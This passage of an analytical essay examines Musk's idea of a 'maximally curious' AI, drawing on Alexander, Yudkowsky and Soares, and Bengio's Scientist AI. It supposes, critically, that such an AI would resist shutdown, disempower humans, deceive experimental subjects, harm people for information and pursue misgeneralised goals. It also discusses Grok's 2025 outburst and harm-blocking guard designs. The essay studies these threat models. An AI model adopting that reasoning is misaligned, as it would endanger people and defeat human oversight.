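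The calculation also changes if the agent has not yet left Earth. If it controls a tenth of the world's electricity, taking the rest would multiply its research by ten, a far larger gain than the few extra robots Musk had in mind. A patient agent might still go to space first, since a few years' delay matters little if it expects to study the universe for billions of years.

But people could be dangerous to it during those years. They might switch it off or build a rival with different goals. If leaving people free carried even a 1 per cent risk of ending its research, the agent would expect to lose 1 per cent of everything it could ever learn. That loss is ten million times the value of the Earth's sunlight in the example. The agent would therefore have a strong motive to stop people from controlling it, though it could remove the risk without killing anyone, for instance by taking away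 their computers and weapons. Musk expects people to lose control anyway, but someone who hopes to keep it should worry more about this motive than about the particle accelerator.

### Does destroying people destroy information?

Musk's best argument is that extinction is irreversible. An agent can usually replace a rock that it dissolves, but if it destroys the only known civilisation, it may never find another. It might also think of new questions about people later, when it could no longer study them. An information-seeking agent would avoid closing off any large source of knowledge for the same reason that it avoids traps, whereas a machine that wanted only paperclips would not have this reason to spare people.

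This gives a curious agent a motive to be careful with us, especially while it knows little. But the motive is to preserve information, and once the agent has recorded that information, the motive no longer gives it a reason to keep us alive. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise their bodies as an inconvenience, and run simulations from the scans. Many of these simulations would be crude, like the citizens in the game *SimCity*, because crude simulations take less computing power.

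A defender could answer that a scan captures people at one moment, while Musk wants the AI to see how humanity develops. Perhaps nothing simpler than a real civilisation would develop in the same way. If so, the agent would need to keep a civilisation going, though not necessarily all of ours. For some questions it would need few people. A random sample of about 9,600 is enough to estimate what share of a population has some trait, to within one percentage point 19 times out of 20, whether that population is one million or eight billion. The agent would need more people to study cities or languages, but it would still not need most of us.

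Even if the agent preserves people at first, it could still destroy them later. Just as the information-seeker did best by leaving the dangerous door until last, the agent could learn what it can from people while they are intact, and only then run the experiments that would destroy them.

### The trouble with being interesting

Human scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but as Alexander says, this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He points out that an AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing. It could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

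Watching happy people would show the agent which things go together with happiness, but to learn which of them cause it, the agent would usually have to change one of them for some people and compare those people with a control group. The formula for information gain has no term for pain, so the agent would be indifferent between two equally informative experiments even if one hurt people, and it would choose the painful one if that were slightly more informative. Human researchers often turn down informative experiments that would hurt people, but only because they or an ethics committee care about something other than information.

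Alexander adds that scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Even if a curious AI decided to make people happy, it would lose interest once it learned the result.

This makes it hard to say whether curiosity would be a safer goal than an arbitrary one. The paperclip maximiser would have no reason to keep people alive once they stopped being useful, so it would probably kill them. A curious agent is more likely to keep some of them alive, but it might keep them in tanks. People who care most about human survival therefore have a reason to prefer the curious agent, but those who think some lives are worse than death may not.

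Musk does not rely on curiosity alone. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best that people could hope for, Musk said he would emphasise to Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. In a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he said that we should try to "imbue AI" with freedom of action and freedom of thought. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026), he also praised a proposal he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference to make an AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

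These values would protect people much more directly. An AI that cared enough about human freedom would refuse to experiment on unwilling people, however much it could learn. It could also be curious, as good scientists are. Alexander also thinks that wanting to understand the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it was not the whole plan for keeping people safe. But then the machine's safety would come from its concern for people, and its designers would have to decide whose idea of freedom to use, which is the problem Musk hoped to avoid by making it curious.

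### Would a truth-seeker tell the truth?

Musk often treats truth-seeking and honesty as the same thing. He told Patel that an AI could "go insane" if it is made to say things it does not believe. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it is, and concludes that it has to deliver them dead.

HAL's story is a good warning against giving a machine conflicting orders. But an agent can lie to others without becoming confused about what is true, as a good poker player does. Patel raised this when Musk said physical reality would be the best test of an AI's work, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI might design an engine that works perfectly and still lie to people about what it had done.

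A knowledge-seeker would even have a special reason to deceive people, because people behave differently when they know someone is studying them and why. Researchers often hide the purpose of an experiment until it is over for this reason. Doctors who test a drug give some patients a placebo and do not tell patients which pill they have. An AI that wanted to know how people really behave could hide much more, perhaps including the experiment itself.

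Patel also objected that people have made great discoveries in physics while serving the Soviet Union or Nazi Germany. Musk answered that scientists who cannot escape a system may work within it without believing in it. That may be true of many of them, but it does not answer the objection, because a physicist who admires the regime can still follow the evidence about rockets. What physicists do to other people depends on their other values.

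### Could anyone build it?

A separate objection is practical. Even if a maximally curious AI would be good for people, nobody knows how to make an AI have exactly this goal. Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI for every action that seems curious and punishes it for every action that does not. The AI passes every test, uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. But all of its training would fit several different goals:

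- The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since it would then know that there was nothing left to locate.
- It might be curious about things that exist but not about things that do not exist yet. It could then forbid people to have children, who would only make the world more complicated.
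- It might measure interest by complexity in the mathematical sense. People are more complex than moon rocks by this measure, but random noise is more complex than people, so it might replace us with noise.

The last two show how much Musk's argument relies on a human sense of what is interesting. Our food, quarrels and history fascinate us, but Alexander suggests that a machine might find the growth of fingerprints more complex than any of these. It could then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone on sludge. A designer could try to prevent this by teaching the machine to share our sense of what is interesting. But people disagree about what is interesting, and their interests are connected to everything else they care about, so describing human curiosity precisely might be about as hard as describing human morality.

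Alexander thinks developers should first learn to make AIs that follow orders. If Musk told an obedient AI to be maximally curious and it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, but an AI with curiosity as its terminal goal would have no reason to listen. Obedience is also easier to test, because companies already use AIs to do what people ask and can find some failures while the systems are still weak. An obedient superintelligence would give great power to whoever commanded it, and Alexander appreciates that Musk does not want to be a dictator. But Musk would still be choosing the goal of a curious AI, and he could not change it later.

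### What Grok's outburst in July 2025 tested

Critics often cite Grok as evidence against Musk's plan. Fortune (2025) reported that on 8 July 2025 Grok attacked Jews on the social network X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it had instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well.

xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a change to the code around the chatbot, which it described as separate from the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the company said, old instructions had made Grok too easily influenced by what users posted on X, including extremist posts. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares report that he had also complained that changing the instructions did not work because the problem lay deeper, in the model itself.

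Whichever explanation is right, nobody has suggested that Grok posted abuse because it was investigating something. xAI and Musk both described it as giving in too easily to the people around it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that xAI later had to tell Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said about controversial topics. A system that wanted the truth would have little reason to start by looking up its owner's opinion.

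The episode is therefore evidence about control. xAI chose the training and wrote the instructions, but it wanted a truth-seeking chatbot and got something else, at least for a day. This gives the practical objection limited support, since a company can fix faulty instructions quickly, and an embarrassing chatbot is far from a superintelligence with the wrong terminal goal. The episode doesn't show how a machine that really wanted to understand the world would treat people, because Grok gave no sign of wanting that. To test that, researchers would first need a system they had good reason to think wanted understanding for its own sake, and then they would need to see what it did when harming someone would teach it more.

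Musk told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers," tools for tracing a model's mistake or deception back to the stage of training that caused it. If they worked well enough, these tools could help with the practical objection by letting a company check whether its AI was curious about the right things. They would not help with the other objections, since an AI could have exactly the goal its makers intended and still decide to keep people in tanks.

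### A machine that understands without wanting to

A machine with no goals could give people much of what Musk hopes for. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop the idea.

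A Scientist AI would learn and predict roughly as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does, but it would not choose actions. It would have no utility function, not even one based on knowledge.

Suppose one machine wants to understand the tides and another merely understands them. Both forecast a 30 per cent chance that a town will flood tomorrow, and a second tide gauge would make the forecast more certain. The first machine has a reason to get the gauge installed, to persuade the council to pay for it, and to stop anyone from switching the machine off before the data arrive. If asked, the second machine can report that another gauge would help and estimate how many bits of information it would provide, but it does not act on the answer.

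Researchers could use such a machine to rank possible experiments by how much they were likely to reveal, and people would turn down the cruel ones. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guard for other AIs. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The guard would have to be accurate and report its estimates honestly, but it would not have to care about people, because its designers would have chosen the limit with people in mind.

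This design removes the motive that makes a knowledge-seeker dangerous, but people could easily put it back. Someone could keep asking the machine which action would teach it the most and have a robot carry out each action. Together, the machine and the robot would be a knowledge-seeking agent, even though the machine had no goal of its own.

Training could also introduce a goal by accident. A machine that predicts a run on a bank may cause one, because people who see the forecast rush to take their money out. If its designers reward it for accurate forecasts, including those the public sees before the outcome, training will favour forecasts that make themselves come true. The machine could end up like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which made its observations simple so that it could predict them. Its designers could avoid this particular problem by scoring only forecasts that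 nobody saw until the outcome was known.
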